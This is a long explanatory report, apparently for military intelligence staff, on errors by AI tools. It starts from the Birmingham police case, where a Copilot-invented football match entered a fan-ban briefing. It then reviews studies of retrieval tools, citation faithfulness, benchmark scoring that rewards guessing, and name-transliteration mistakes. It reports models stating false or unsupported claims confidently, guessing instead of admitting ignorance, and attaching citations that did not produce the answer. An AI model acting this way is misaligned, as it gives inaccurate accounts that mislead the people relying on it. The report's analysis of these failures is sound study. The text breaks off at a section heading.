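Part of Cooke's evidence is the direction of the errors. Careless people make mistakes in both directions, but every item on his list makes the disorder look worse or the Maccabi fans more dangerous, except the West Ham match, which is neutral. How he chose the items could explain some of that pattern, but it seems unlikely that he left out a matching list of errors in the fans' favour.

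The police also apparently spoke to no foreign force except the Dutch, who had dealt with a violent night, even though Maccabi had since played elsewhere in Europe. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said in a statement to Parliament carried by Westminster Brief that matches in Greece, Ukraine and Denmark had gone more peacefully. In Birmingham, officers consulted a national Jewish security charity before the decision but did not consult the local Jewish community until afterwards, so they missed people who might have disagreed with them.

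According to the Home Affairs Committee, the police had intelligence in early September that some local people were talking of arming themselves against the visiting fans. But the material they presented to the advisory group dealt mostly with the danger from the fans.

Mahmood's summary, that the force wanted a ban and looked only for evidence in favour of one, is stronger than what Cooke wrote. Cooke credited the force with "a genuine desire to accommodate" the fans at first, and found no sign of antisemitism or malign intent. The bias seems to have begun after the call with the Dutch. If so, it cannot explain why the intelligence manager passed on the West Ham match, because that happened on 5 September, when the plan was still to let the fans in. It better explains why nobody in October questioned the claims about the river or the taxi drivers, whether a person or a language model first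 wrote them.

Some critics think the inspection was itself one-sided. Middle East Eye quoted Ayoub Khan, a Birmingham MP, complaining that Muslims "were not consulted", and reported a similar objection from Jewish Voice for Liberation, a group critical of Israel. The interviewees Cooke named include Israel's chargé d'affaires, the government's adviser on antisemitism and a Jewish representative council, but no Muslim organisation, although he planned to speak to more local representatives. The complaint has some weight when judging how afraid local people were and how justified their fear was, but it has very little bearing on the invented match or the Dutch figures.

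### Investigations and new rules

Guildford stepped down in January 2026, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings* reports that his temporary successor, Scott Green, accepted Cooke's findings in full and suspended the use of Copilot. The JC reported that an ethics panel had already questioned whether the force should use AI at all. The newspaper's wording leaves unclear whether this was some weeks before the report went out or some weeks before the false match came to light.

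By 26 August 2026 the IOPC had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and was investigating five people. It saw an indication of possible gross misconduct by three of them: Guildford, a staff member, and a senior officer who led the work on the report. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from "AI searches" and did nothing afterwards to keep it out of briefings. The plural "searches" is consistent with the committee's statement that Copilot supplied more than the football match. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

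The inspectorate published its final report in September. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report repeats the finding about Copilot and recommends that national guidance on intelligence management cover AI. Chief constables would have to set up quality checks for any intelligence product made with AI's help. Members of advisory groups should declare when they have used AI tools and always have a person verify the output.

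A declaration of AI use would have helped a lot in this case, because senior officers spent more than a month denying that AI had been used when one line in the original email could have prevented the mistake. The requirement for human verification is weaker unless it specifies what the person must open and compare. Several people handled the claim about the West Ham match, and each could have believed that someone else had verified it. Banning Copilot would not have prevented the error in the figure of 5,000 officers.

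The force's record keeping was also poor outside this operation. In the force's *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*, Joyce (2026) gave its information governance the lowest of four ratings and named record keeping as a common root cause of problems across many areas. She still judged the force's controls "good" overall, and her team had done no audit work on the football case.

### What carries over to a military staff

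Staff in any headquarters would recognise the route the invented match took. Suppose an intelligence officer asks a chatbot when an enemy brigade last crossed a certain river, and emails the answer to the planners. The planners put it in the plan, credited to the officer or to no one. Everyone who then reads the plan gets the answer from a colleague, much as the recipients of the report on the Chinese ship appeared to have got theirs from an analyst. If a reviewer asks "did we use AI for this?", someone who doesn't know about the chatbot may honestly answer no.

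The police report of 24 October had to justify a ban that was already in place and under criticism. A military staff is in a similar position when it updates a target folder or an estimate after the commander has chosen a course of action. It is likely to welcome supporting claims more readily than it checks them, and a chatbot makes such claims very easy to obtain.

A military reviewer would also be mistaken to check only the passages marked as AI's work. In Birmingham, that check would have caught the invented match and perhaps the claim about the river, but missed the inflated number of officers.

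Other features of the case do not carry over to military intelligence. The Dutch police were friendly, kept records and answered when British inspectors and journalists called, whereas an enemy brigade will not confirm how many men it had at a crossing. Football fixtures are public, but the reader of a classified summary may have no access to the report behind it. Even with these advantages, and the help of a leaked document, a newspaper and a parliamentary committee, the chief constable did not learn where the match had come from until 11 weeks after the report was written. A staff planning an attack for the next morning has to find the error by itself overnight. However, a military staff has trained analysts who can question one another's work, and the advisory group had none.

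The intelligence manager also asked a general chatbot a question about history, whereas a military staff would more often want a tool that retrieves information from its own reports. Retrieval would not necessarily prevent errors like the one about the canal, where the police had the right documents and still got the story backwards.

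## Tests of tools that answer from supplied documents

Legal publishers have sold retrieval tools to lawyers since 2023, and some advertised them as free of hallucinations. Tests of these products, and of the kind of model they use, show that the model still makes errors when it has the documents in its prompt.

### How a retrieval tool produces an answer

Suppose the imaginary brigade staff from the first section has a database of 40,000 reports, and an analyst asks the tool where the headquarters of the 9th Rifle Brigade is. This time the database includes the 9 March report that the headquarters moved from Kessen to a sawmill at Torvin. An error at any stage can still make the tool's answer wrong.

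First, software splits the reports into passages, because the whole collection will not fit into a prompt. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, split Wikipedia pages into passages of 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, and put the page's title at the top of each. The title helps because a passage often depends on what came before it. If the report names the brigade in its first line and mentions the sawmill four paragraphs later, the later passage does not show whose headquarters moved. A split can also remove a warning. The opening paragraph might say that the source is a deserter who heard about the move from a driver, and a model that receives only the later passage cannot include that warning in its answer.

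Next, the software indexes the passages. A keyword index records which words occur where. Many tools also turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "headquarters" can then find "command post", but it can also find passages that are only superficially similar. For *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led study of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It answered with a real case by another judge. The plaintiff was called William Luther, and the researchers think the words "judge" and "Luther" probably produced the match. A search for the 9th Rifle Brigade could return the 9th Rifle Regiment in the same way. Rare unit names cause further problems.

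The search can miss the right document when choosing the right search words requires already knowing part of the answer. One of the study's questions, from a bar exam, was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The issue was negligence, but the tool fetched material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. An analyst who asks "Will the brigade attack?" has a similar problem, since the most useful reports may be about fuel, bridges or cancelled leave.

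A ranking program then sorts the results and keeps a few. Wallat and colleagues fetched 30 passages per question and gave the model five, so the model never saw a passage ranked sixth. If the brigade spent two months in Kessen, the database may hold fifty reports that place it there and one that reports the move. Ranking by similarity to the question does not favor the report of the move. Lawyers have the same problem with overruled cases, which match a question as well as valid ones do.

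A model can merge two sources when it writes its answer. Lexis+ AI confused "equity clean-up", a rule about which issues a court may decide together, with "clean hands", a rule against claimants who have acted in bad faith, and cited a case that discusses only the second. A model can also fill a gap from memory. Another tool, Ask Practical Law AI, stated that an old standard for abortion laws still applied, and cited three articles that all discuss the Supreme Court's reversal of it. The model's training data probably contained far more text about the old standard. A model can also drop a hedge, so that "may have moved to Torvin" becomes "has moved to Torvin". The same tool made a similar error with a rule on the last words of dying people. The rule admits them as evidence only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases, but the tool wrote that the rule was commonly used in homicide cases and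 might apply in any case.

Some tools add citations only after the model has written the answer. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the tool added citations in a second pass and left out any case that Westlaw's database marks as no longer good law. Readers therefore had no link to show them that the case had been overruled.

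### The Stanford study of legal research tools, 2024

Legal research is a good stand-in for intelligence analysis. Lawyers search a closed collection, must cite the exact document, and can face serious consequences for a mistake. A New York lawyer, for example, faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Newer legal documents can supersede older ones, as newer intelligence reports can. A judgment contains both each side's arguments and the court's decision, much as an interrogation report contains both the prisoner's claims and the interrogator's opinion of them. But professionals write legal texts in careful prose, and an expert can usually establish the right answer. An intelligence database also contains rough translations and deliberate lies, so a tool might well do worse on it than on legal texts.

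The publisher LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and its competitor Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had made similar claims. Magesh and colleagues tested these claims with 202 questions, which they registered publicly beforehand so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools failed. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 were on points where the law differs between courts or had recently changed, 30 were on simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put every question to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, which was given no documents.

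The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support it, so the term covered unsupported claims and false inferences as well as fabrications. An answer was accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but had no citations. Another grader re-marked 48 answers without seeing the first marks and agreed on 85 per cent of them.

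| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it so rarely gave a complete answer. It searched a library of articles by the publisher's own lawyers and had no direct access to cases or statutes. The last column, calculated by division from the others, shows that nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

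Westlaw's figure may partly reflect the length of its answers. They averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. One false sentence was enough to fail an answer of any length, so longer answers had more chances to fail. The study doesn't give an error rate per sentence, which might have been more favorable to Westlaw.

The tools displayed the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answers and identify likely causes of the hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20 per cent of Westlaw's. Westlaw often found relevant documents but misread them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61 per cent of its hallucinations.

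Westlaw's tool misreported several rulings as the opposite of what the court had decided. It also wrote that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. In a case about property in the online game Second Life, it presented a statement by the company being sued as the court's own finding. A model that made the same mistake with an interrogation report would present a prisoner's boast as the interrogator's assessment.

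In all these examples the case cited is real. LexisNexis's promise was true in the narrow sense that its links led to existing documents, including the link for the fictional judge. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader must open and understand the source to find them. The claim about Colonel Rell in the brigade's summary was the same kind of error.

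The percentages are out of date. The researchers tested products from early 2024, and LexisNexis had released a second version of its tool before the June edition of the study. They also deliberately chose hard questions, and say their figures do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in ordinary use. The descriptions of how the tools failed are probably less dated than the percentages.

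### How much the documents help

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. The comparison is most direct for Westlaw's tool, which appears to have been built on GPT-4. The study supports retrieval, but less strongly than the overall rates suggest, because part of the tools' advantage came from answering fewer questions. When Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The researchers had also instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to answer falsely when it would otherwise have declined.

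*The FACTS Leaderboard*, by Google researchers (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), describes a set of tests for factual accuracy. Some questions take two steps to answer, such as one that identifies a drug only by its database number and asks when a regulator gave it a special status. On an early set of these questions, the Gemini models of the time got 30 per cent right without web search and only 38 per cent with it.

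A later model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained much more from search. For the final version of the search test, the researchers removed every question that the model had answered correctly without searching. With search, it got 60 per cent of the remaining questions right. Keeping only the questions the model had missed exaggerates the benefit of search, because the model would probably get some of them right on a second attempt without it, but that can hardly account for a gain of 60 points. Retrieval seems to help much more when the model is good at using what it finds.

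The argument for giving a model documents is simpler for a military staff, because a model without them can only decline or guess when asked about yesterday's intercepts. A cited answer also gives a reviewer a source to check. But a more realistic alternative to a retrieval tool than a model without documents is an analyst with an ordinary search box, and neither of these studies measured how often such an analyst would have made the same mistakes.

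### Scores in 2025 and 2026

FACTS Grounding, one of Google's tests, covers only the writing, not the search. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. Two other language models judge the answer. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim or is too vague to meet the request. A score of 70 therefore does not mean that 30 per cent of the answers contained hallucinations, and it is an even poorer guide to the share of false sentences.

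These are some of the scores that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, with margins of error of about two or three points.

| Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2 | GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 | Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 |

Two of the four newer models did better than their predecessors and two did worse. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than its predecessor, far more than the margin of error. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.17, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, only two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from December. The companies have released several stronger models since, so the best score today may be a good deal higher.

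These numbers are not comparable with older ones because the test's judges have changed. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, a 2025 review, reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first version of the test with 83.6 per cent. The requests have stayed the same since then, so the apparent decline in the top score is probably due to stricter marking.

The marking is also rather unreliable. Cheng and colleagues compared their two judge models with human raters on 320 answers, of which the humans accepted about 79 per cent. The published rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about 77 per cent and GPT-5 only 64 per cent. The average is 70 per cent, so the scores may well be lower than human raters would give. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also accepted about half of the answers that the humans had rejected, and GPT-5 accepted about a third. A gap of three or four points between two models is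 therefore not a good reason for a headquarters to buy one over the other.

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs its own leaderboard. It has models summarise more than 7,700 articles, in fields from sport to law, and runs its detector on the summaries. Soon after Gemini 3 Pro came out in late 2025, the detector found hallucinations in 13.6 per cent of that model's summaries. The rates for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were also above 10 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3 per cent. Models made more errors on longer and more technical articles, so they may also make more when summarising long equipment reports.

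Some of the most capable models did surprisingly badly. Vectara doesn't explain why, but it tells the models not to make inferences or use outside knowledge, and a model trained to reason may be more inclined to add its own conclusions. If that is the cause, the same tendency could be useful in an estimate, where the commander wants conclusions, but harmful in a summary of the day's intercepts. A staff might sensibly use different models for the two jobs.

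FACTS also has a test in which the model chooses its own web searches, as an agent does, typically three to five per question. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.8 per cent of these questions right in December 2025, and The Aggregate Digest reported 85.56 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in March 2026. The test ranks models by how many questions they get right, which is not quite what an intelligence staff needs. GPT-5 ranks above Claude 4.5 Opus, with 77.7 per cent right against 73.2 per cent. But Claude declined to answer more often, and it gave wrong answers to about 10 per cent of the questions, against 13 per cent for GPT-5. If a wrong location for a headquarters does more harm than no answer, Claude was the better choice of the two.

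Newer models tend to make fewer errors than models released a year or two earlier, but a particular upgrade can increase errors. A headquarters that relies on one of these tools should keep a set of questions about its own reports, with known answers, and ask them again whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Correct citations that the model did not use

The FACTS search test compares the final answer with a known one and does not check citations, so an agent could get full marks while citing a page unrelated to its answer. SourceCheckup, a system for testing medical answers, checks the citations instead. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used it to test five models on 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. For each pair, GPT-4 judged whether the source supported the statement, and its verdicts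 matched those of a panel of doctors 88 per cent of the time. The five models are long out of date, but the method would suit an agent that writes a ten-page assessment with a hundred citations, because it can show which statements lack support instead of giving the whole assessment a single pass or fail.

Even a citation that passes this test can mislead. Wallat and colleagues distinguish a correct citation, whose source supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose source also helped to produce it. In their example, a model has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes that down, and then attaches a retrieved document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the model would have written the same thing without the document, and readers can't tell this from the answer.

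This could matter with an enemy commander, though it doesn't with Berlin. Suppose a model learned from old news stories that Colonel Rell leads the 9th Rifle Brigade, and cites a recent report that confirms it. The citation is correct today, but after Rell leaves, the model may go on naming him and cite any report in which his name appears. If a staff withdraws a source, for example because it turns out to be an enemy plant, the staff will also want to remove every claim that came from it. If the citations do not show where the claims came from, a search for that report's number will miss some of those claims and flag others that never depended on it.

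Wallat and colleagues tested for this with Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to give cited answers. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document that gave no real support for the answer, and asked the question again. The phrase reappeared in 63 to 70 per cent of the new answers. In those cases, the model cited the altered document for the phrase 12 per cent of the time when the document was random, 57 per cent when it was on the right topic but had not been cited before, and 55 per cent when the model had previously cited it for something else.

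This suggests that the model chose its citations partly by matching words. The paper's summary overstates the result by saying that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness. That figure applies only to one kind of document that the researchers had doctored. It is also not absurd to cite a document about penguins that had "Emperor penguin" added at the end. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is limited, since they tested one model and could not see whether the added words had changed how it reached its answer. Still, in their setup Command R+ first wrote an answer without citations and then a version with them, so it would be surprising if every citation were faithful.

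A reviewer can open the cited report to see whether it supports the statement, which is enough for most of a daily summary. For a claim that an attack depends on, the staff could also try a test that follows from Wallat and colleagues' definition. They would change the place name in a copy of the cited report, say from Torvin to Dorva, and ask the question again. If the tool still answers "Torvin", the answer came from another document or from the model's memory.

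## Tests on rare names, foreign languages and intercepted speech

When the documents in the prompt do not contain an answer, a language model can decline to answer or rely on what it learned in training. Its memory is good enough to name the capital of Germany, but not a brigade commander who has appeared in two local newspapers. Most of the people and units an intelligence staff asks about are that obscure, and the sources are often in a foreign language or come from a bad recording.

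### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why models make mistakes about obscure facts. The argument concerns a base model, before the further training that turns it into an assistant.

The argument applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If the training text doesn't give a person's birthday, the model has no basis for choosing one of the 365 dates over another. By contrast, it can form the plural of a word that isn't in its training text, because plurals follow rules.

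Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts the training text leaves out by building on a method of Alan Turing's, which counts the items that appear exactly once. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 mentions of who commands a unit, and 200 of them concern units that come up only once. Roughly 20 per cent of any further mentions would then concern units that had not come up before. A base model that writes text resembling its training text will mention unfamiliar units about as often, and will have to guess who commands them. Its error rate on facts of this kind should therefore be at least about 20 per cent.

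The facts a model has read only once help estimate how many it has never read. A model could remember all of these facts and still make mistakes about units it never read about.

The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of once-seen facts, N is the number of training examples, and E is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, and base models tend to be well calibrated in a similar sense.

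The correction terms can make the floor much lower than it is in the short version of the argument. If s is 20 per cent, the facts are birthdays and the model is perfectly calibrated, the floor is only about 8 per cent with a million training examples and 18 per cent with 100 million.

The proof also assumes that each question has one correct answer with one way to write it, that the answers are random and independent of each other, that the training text contains no errors, and that users ask about things as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more mistakes when the training text contains errors or an answer can be worded in several ways. Models make fewer mistakes when facts follow patterns, as some military facts do. For instance, a brigade's headquarters is usually within reach of its battalions. But the name of a commander, the number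 of a report or the frequency of a radio net is nearly as arbitrary as a birthday, so a model's memory is least trustworthy for these details.

### How scoring rewards a guess

This result doesn't prevent a finished assistant from answering "I don't know". A model that always did so would never be wrong, but it would be useless and, in the technical sense, badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They blame assistants' continued guessing on the tests that developers use to compare models.

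Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine are marked this way. The other, WildBench, can give some credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

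Now suppose that a wrong answer costs three points and declining still scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, an answer is worth p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, on average. This is positive only when p is above 0.75. A model that is 80 per cent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60 per cent sure loses 0.6. More generally, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. A threshold of 50 per cent needs a penalty of one point, and a threshold of 90 per cent needs nine. (The paper prints a penalty of two points for the 75 per cent threshold, but its own formula gives three.)

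A penalty for wrong answers can change which of two models scores higher. For example, two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions about enemy officers correctly without guessing. The cautious model declines the other 40, while the bold one guesses and gets four right. With no penalty, the bold model scores 64 points and the cautious one 60. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, the bold model loses 108 points for its 36 wrong answers and scores −44.

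Kalai and colleagues want every question in the ordinary tests to include such a threshold. A staff could do the same in its own prompts, perhaps with a high threshold for a target folder and a low one for a list of leads that analysts will check anyway. This would help only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy reasonably well. Further training can weaken that match. GPT-4, for example, was better calibrated before reinforcement learning than after it.

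Test scores may not be the main cause, even if the arithmetic is right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the point about scoring but adds two other causes. Reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, may give higher scores to long, confident answers, and fine-tuning can make a model's answers sound more certain than they should. New marking schemes for public tests would not change either of these. The paper that blames test scoring has four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI. The company decides for itself what to reward in training, so they had some interest in blaming the leaderboards. Other companies have also produced models that usually decline to answer when they lack the information.

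The argument is about short questions with one right answer, so it covers only part of the problem in military reports. It has little bearing on cases where a model reads a real cargo list and draws the wrong conclusion. It partly applies to retrieval tools, because ordinary marking still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

### When a familiar name suppresses a refusal

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes part of the mechanism by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't. By default, internal signals led the model to say it lacked the information. When a prompt contained a well-known name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal suppressed that default and the model answered. When the name was unfamiliar, as with Michael Batkin,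 the model declined to answer.

The researchers then artificially switched on the "known" signal while asking about Batkin, and the model claimed, fairly consistently, that he played chess. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the signal themselves and saw the answer change. Anthropic thinks the signal also switches on wrongly without intervention when a model recognises a name but knows little else about the person.

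That combination is a problem for a military staff, since many names are half familiar. Several armies have had a 4th Armoured Brigade, so the name may well be familiar to a model whose training data contained nothing about the brigade in question. A colonel who shares a name with a footballer raises a similar risk. It is unclear how far the finding holds for current models, which are much larger and trained differently. But it suggests that questions about invented names are too easy a test, because a model that correctly declines them may still make up answers about real but obscure officers.

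### Scores on obscure facts

The best-known early test of how well models answer questions about rare subjects is PopQA, which Mallen, Asai and colleagues introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023). They asked models simple questions, such as a person's occupation or place of birth, and measured each subject's fame by its Wikipedia page views. Models of the time did much better on famous subjects than on obscure ones. Larger models improved mainly on the famous subjects, while fetching documents for the model to consult helped most with the obscure ones.

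A more recent test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), measures both what models know and whether they admit ignorance. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty. The models get no documents or search tools, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. In one question, reprinted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models must give the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given".

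Another model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Jackson and colleagues also publish a "hallucination rate", which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. A rate of 50 per cent therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give a fully correct one, not in half of all cases.

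When the test launched in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39 per cent, but their hallucination rates were 81 and 64 per cent. GPT-5 so gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions. Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer questions correctly, 36 per cent, but guessed less often and came first with a score of 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. One model attempted 42 per cent of the questions, and the others all attempted at least 65 per cent.

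Scores have since risen a great deal. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), by Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, gives results on an updated version. Its figures work out to roughly these results per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 44 |
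| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 13 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers of the three models and would rank first under ordinary marking, but it finishes last by a wide margin when each error loses three points. The instructions don't include this penalty, and Claude might decline to answer more often if they did. Still, an intelligence section that wants a model to fill in names from memory should prefer either Gemini model, though one that checks every name anyway might reasonably prefer Claude.

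OpenAI's newest models guess even more often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 50 per cent in October. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it answers correctly, so a model can have wide knowledge and still guess often.

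A low hallucination rate is not enough on its own either. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably knows very little and declines to answer almost every question.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models about particular entities and checks whether each response fits the entity's description. Two older, small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave a fitting response 38.8 per cent of the time. Llama hallucinated in 30 per cent of cases and Gemma in almost 59 per cent, because Llama declined about 31 per cent of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3 per cent. Several other models declined more often than Llama. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, and gpt-oss-20b declined 56 per cent. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines should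 at least tell the user where to look, which for an analyst could mean naming the cell that holds the intercepts.

None of these scores measures how often a model would be wrong about an enemy's battalion commanders. The questions in AA-Omniscience were chosen for difficulty, not for how often people have written about the subject, and the answers all come from published sources. Many facts about an enemy brigade have never been published, so a model would probably answer a far smaller share of questions about it correctly. The hallucination rate may be a somewhat better guide, since it covers only questions the model didn't answer correctly, but Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that results carry over to other sets of questions.

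### Poor knowledge and bad translation

A language model's wrong statement about a foreign army can come from missing facts, a bad translation or a muddled name. More training text may supply the missing facts but will not necessarily resolve the confusion when two linguists have spelled the same name differently.

One way to test whether a model lacks a fact is to ask about it in two languages. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) did this with facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of the tested languages. Models often answered correctly in the article's language and failed in another. They had learned the fact but could not reliably recall it in the other language. An analyst who gets a poor answer in English about a Syrian officer should therefore try the question in Arabic before concluding that the model lacks the information.

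*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of models built mainly for Arabic, tests whether models decline to answer when they don't know, using an English quiz of short factual questions and an Arabic version of it. When the six Jais 3 models could not give the right answer, they usually declined, in both languages. Most of the open rival models, and two of the three frontier models, answered almost every such question with a guess. The developer was testing its own product, and the results cover only the models' most thorough reasoning mode. But the rivals guessed in English as well as in Arabic, which suggests that guessing depends more on how a developer trains a model than on the language of the question.

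Mistranslation is a separate problem because it can happen even when the model has the correct document. In Russian, *diviziya* means a division, perhaps ten thousand soldiers, while *divizion* usually means an artillery battalion of a few hundred. A model that translates *divizion* as "division" reports a huge formation that isn't there. The citation will lead to a real report about a real unit, and the English version will support the claim, so someone has to check the Russian word to catch the error.

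A test for mistranslation would give the model short military texts with known translations and count the errors in unit size, number, date and negation, which do the most damage. A factual quiz in Arabic or Russian would not reveal this weakness, since a model can answer thousands of questions correctly and still mistranslate one word in an intercept. A staff with two linguists could make the translation test from its own old reports in a few days.

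### One colonel with two spellings

Arabic writing normally leaves out short vowels, and people in different countries pronounce some letters differently. The first letter of the name Jamal sounds like an English "j" in much of the Arab world but like a hard "g" in Cairo. The surname Qasim also appears in English as Qassem, Kassem and Kasim. Two competent linguists can therefore read the same Arabic letters, and one can write "Jamal Qasim" while the other writes "Gamal Kassem".

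Imagine that Colonel Jamal Qasim commands an enemy armoured brigade. The staff's database contains three translated reports.

| Report | What the translation says | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Signals report 88, 2 May | Col. Jamal Qasim orders the brigade to refuel | The commander gave an order |
| Document report 41, 3 May | Col. Gamal Kassem signs the brigade's leave list | The same man signed a list |
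| Signals report 93, 6 May | Col. Qasim has gone to hospital | The commander is ill |

The staff asks a model for the brigade's order of battle. The model treats Qasim and Kassem as two colonels in the same brigade. It lists Qasim as commander because he gives orders to the whole brigade. Kassem must also be listed with a post, and a colonel who signs leave lists could plausibly be the deputy, so the model writes "Deputy commander: Col. Gamal Kassem". After the report of 6 May, it changes the entry to "Col. Kassem has probably assumed command".

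Every source is real and every translation is acceptable. The model wrongly inferred a second colonel from the two spellings and called him the deputy, though no report mentions one. The effect on the order of battle is the same as if the model had invented a man. The staff now believes that the brigade has a healthy commander with experience of the unit, when its only known colonel is in hospital.

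The mistake then becomes harder to find, because an analyst who searches for "Kassem" to learn more about the new commander gets only the reports that use this spelling. If one linguist always writes "Kassem", those reports may show a busy officer with his own signature, radio habits and movements. A second analyst who searches for "Qasim" gets a different set. Neither search returns both sets, so neither analyst can see signs that the two colonels are the same man, such as the fact that they are never in different places at the same time.

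Merging similar names automatically is risky as well. Jamal and Qasim are both common names, so another Jamal Qasim may well command an engineer battalion 50 kilometres away. If software merges their records, the brigade commander will appear to have travelled between two headquarters overnight, and an analyst might read that as a sign of a coming operation.

A sensible safeguard is to store the name in the original script next to every translation, give each person an identity number, and record who decided that two names belong to one man. In this example, a linguist who saw the same Arabic letters in all three reports would at least ask whether Qasim and Kassem were one person. A model could help by listing possible matches for the linguist to confirm. Until someone has settled the question, the order of battle should list "one or two colonels". Town names also vary in spelling, and a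 wrong match there puts a unit in the wrong place on the map.

### Words that nobody spoke

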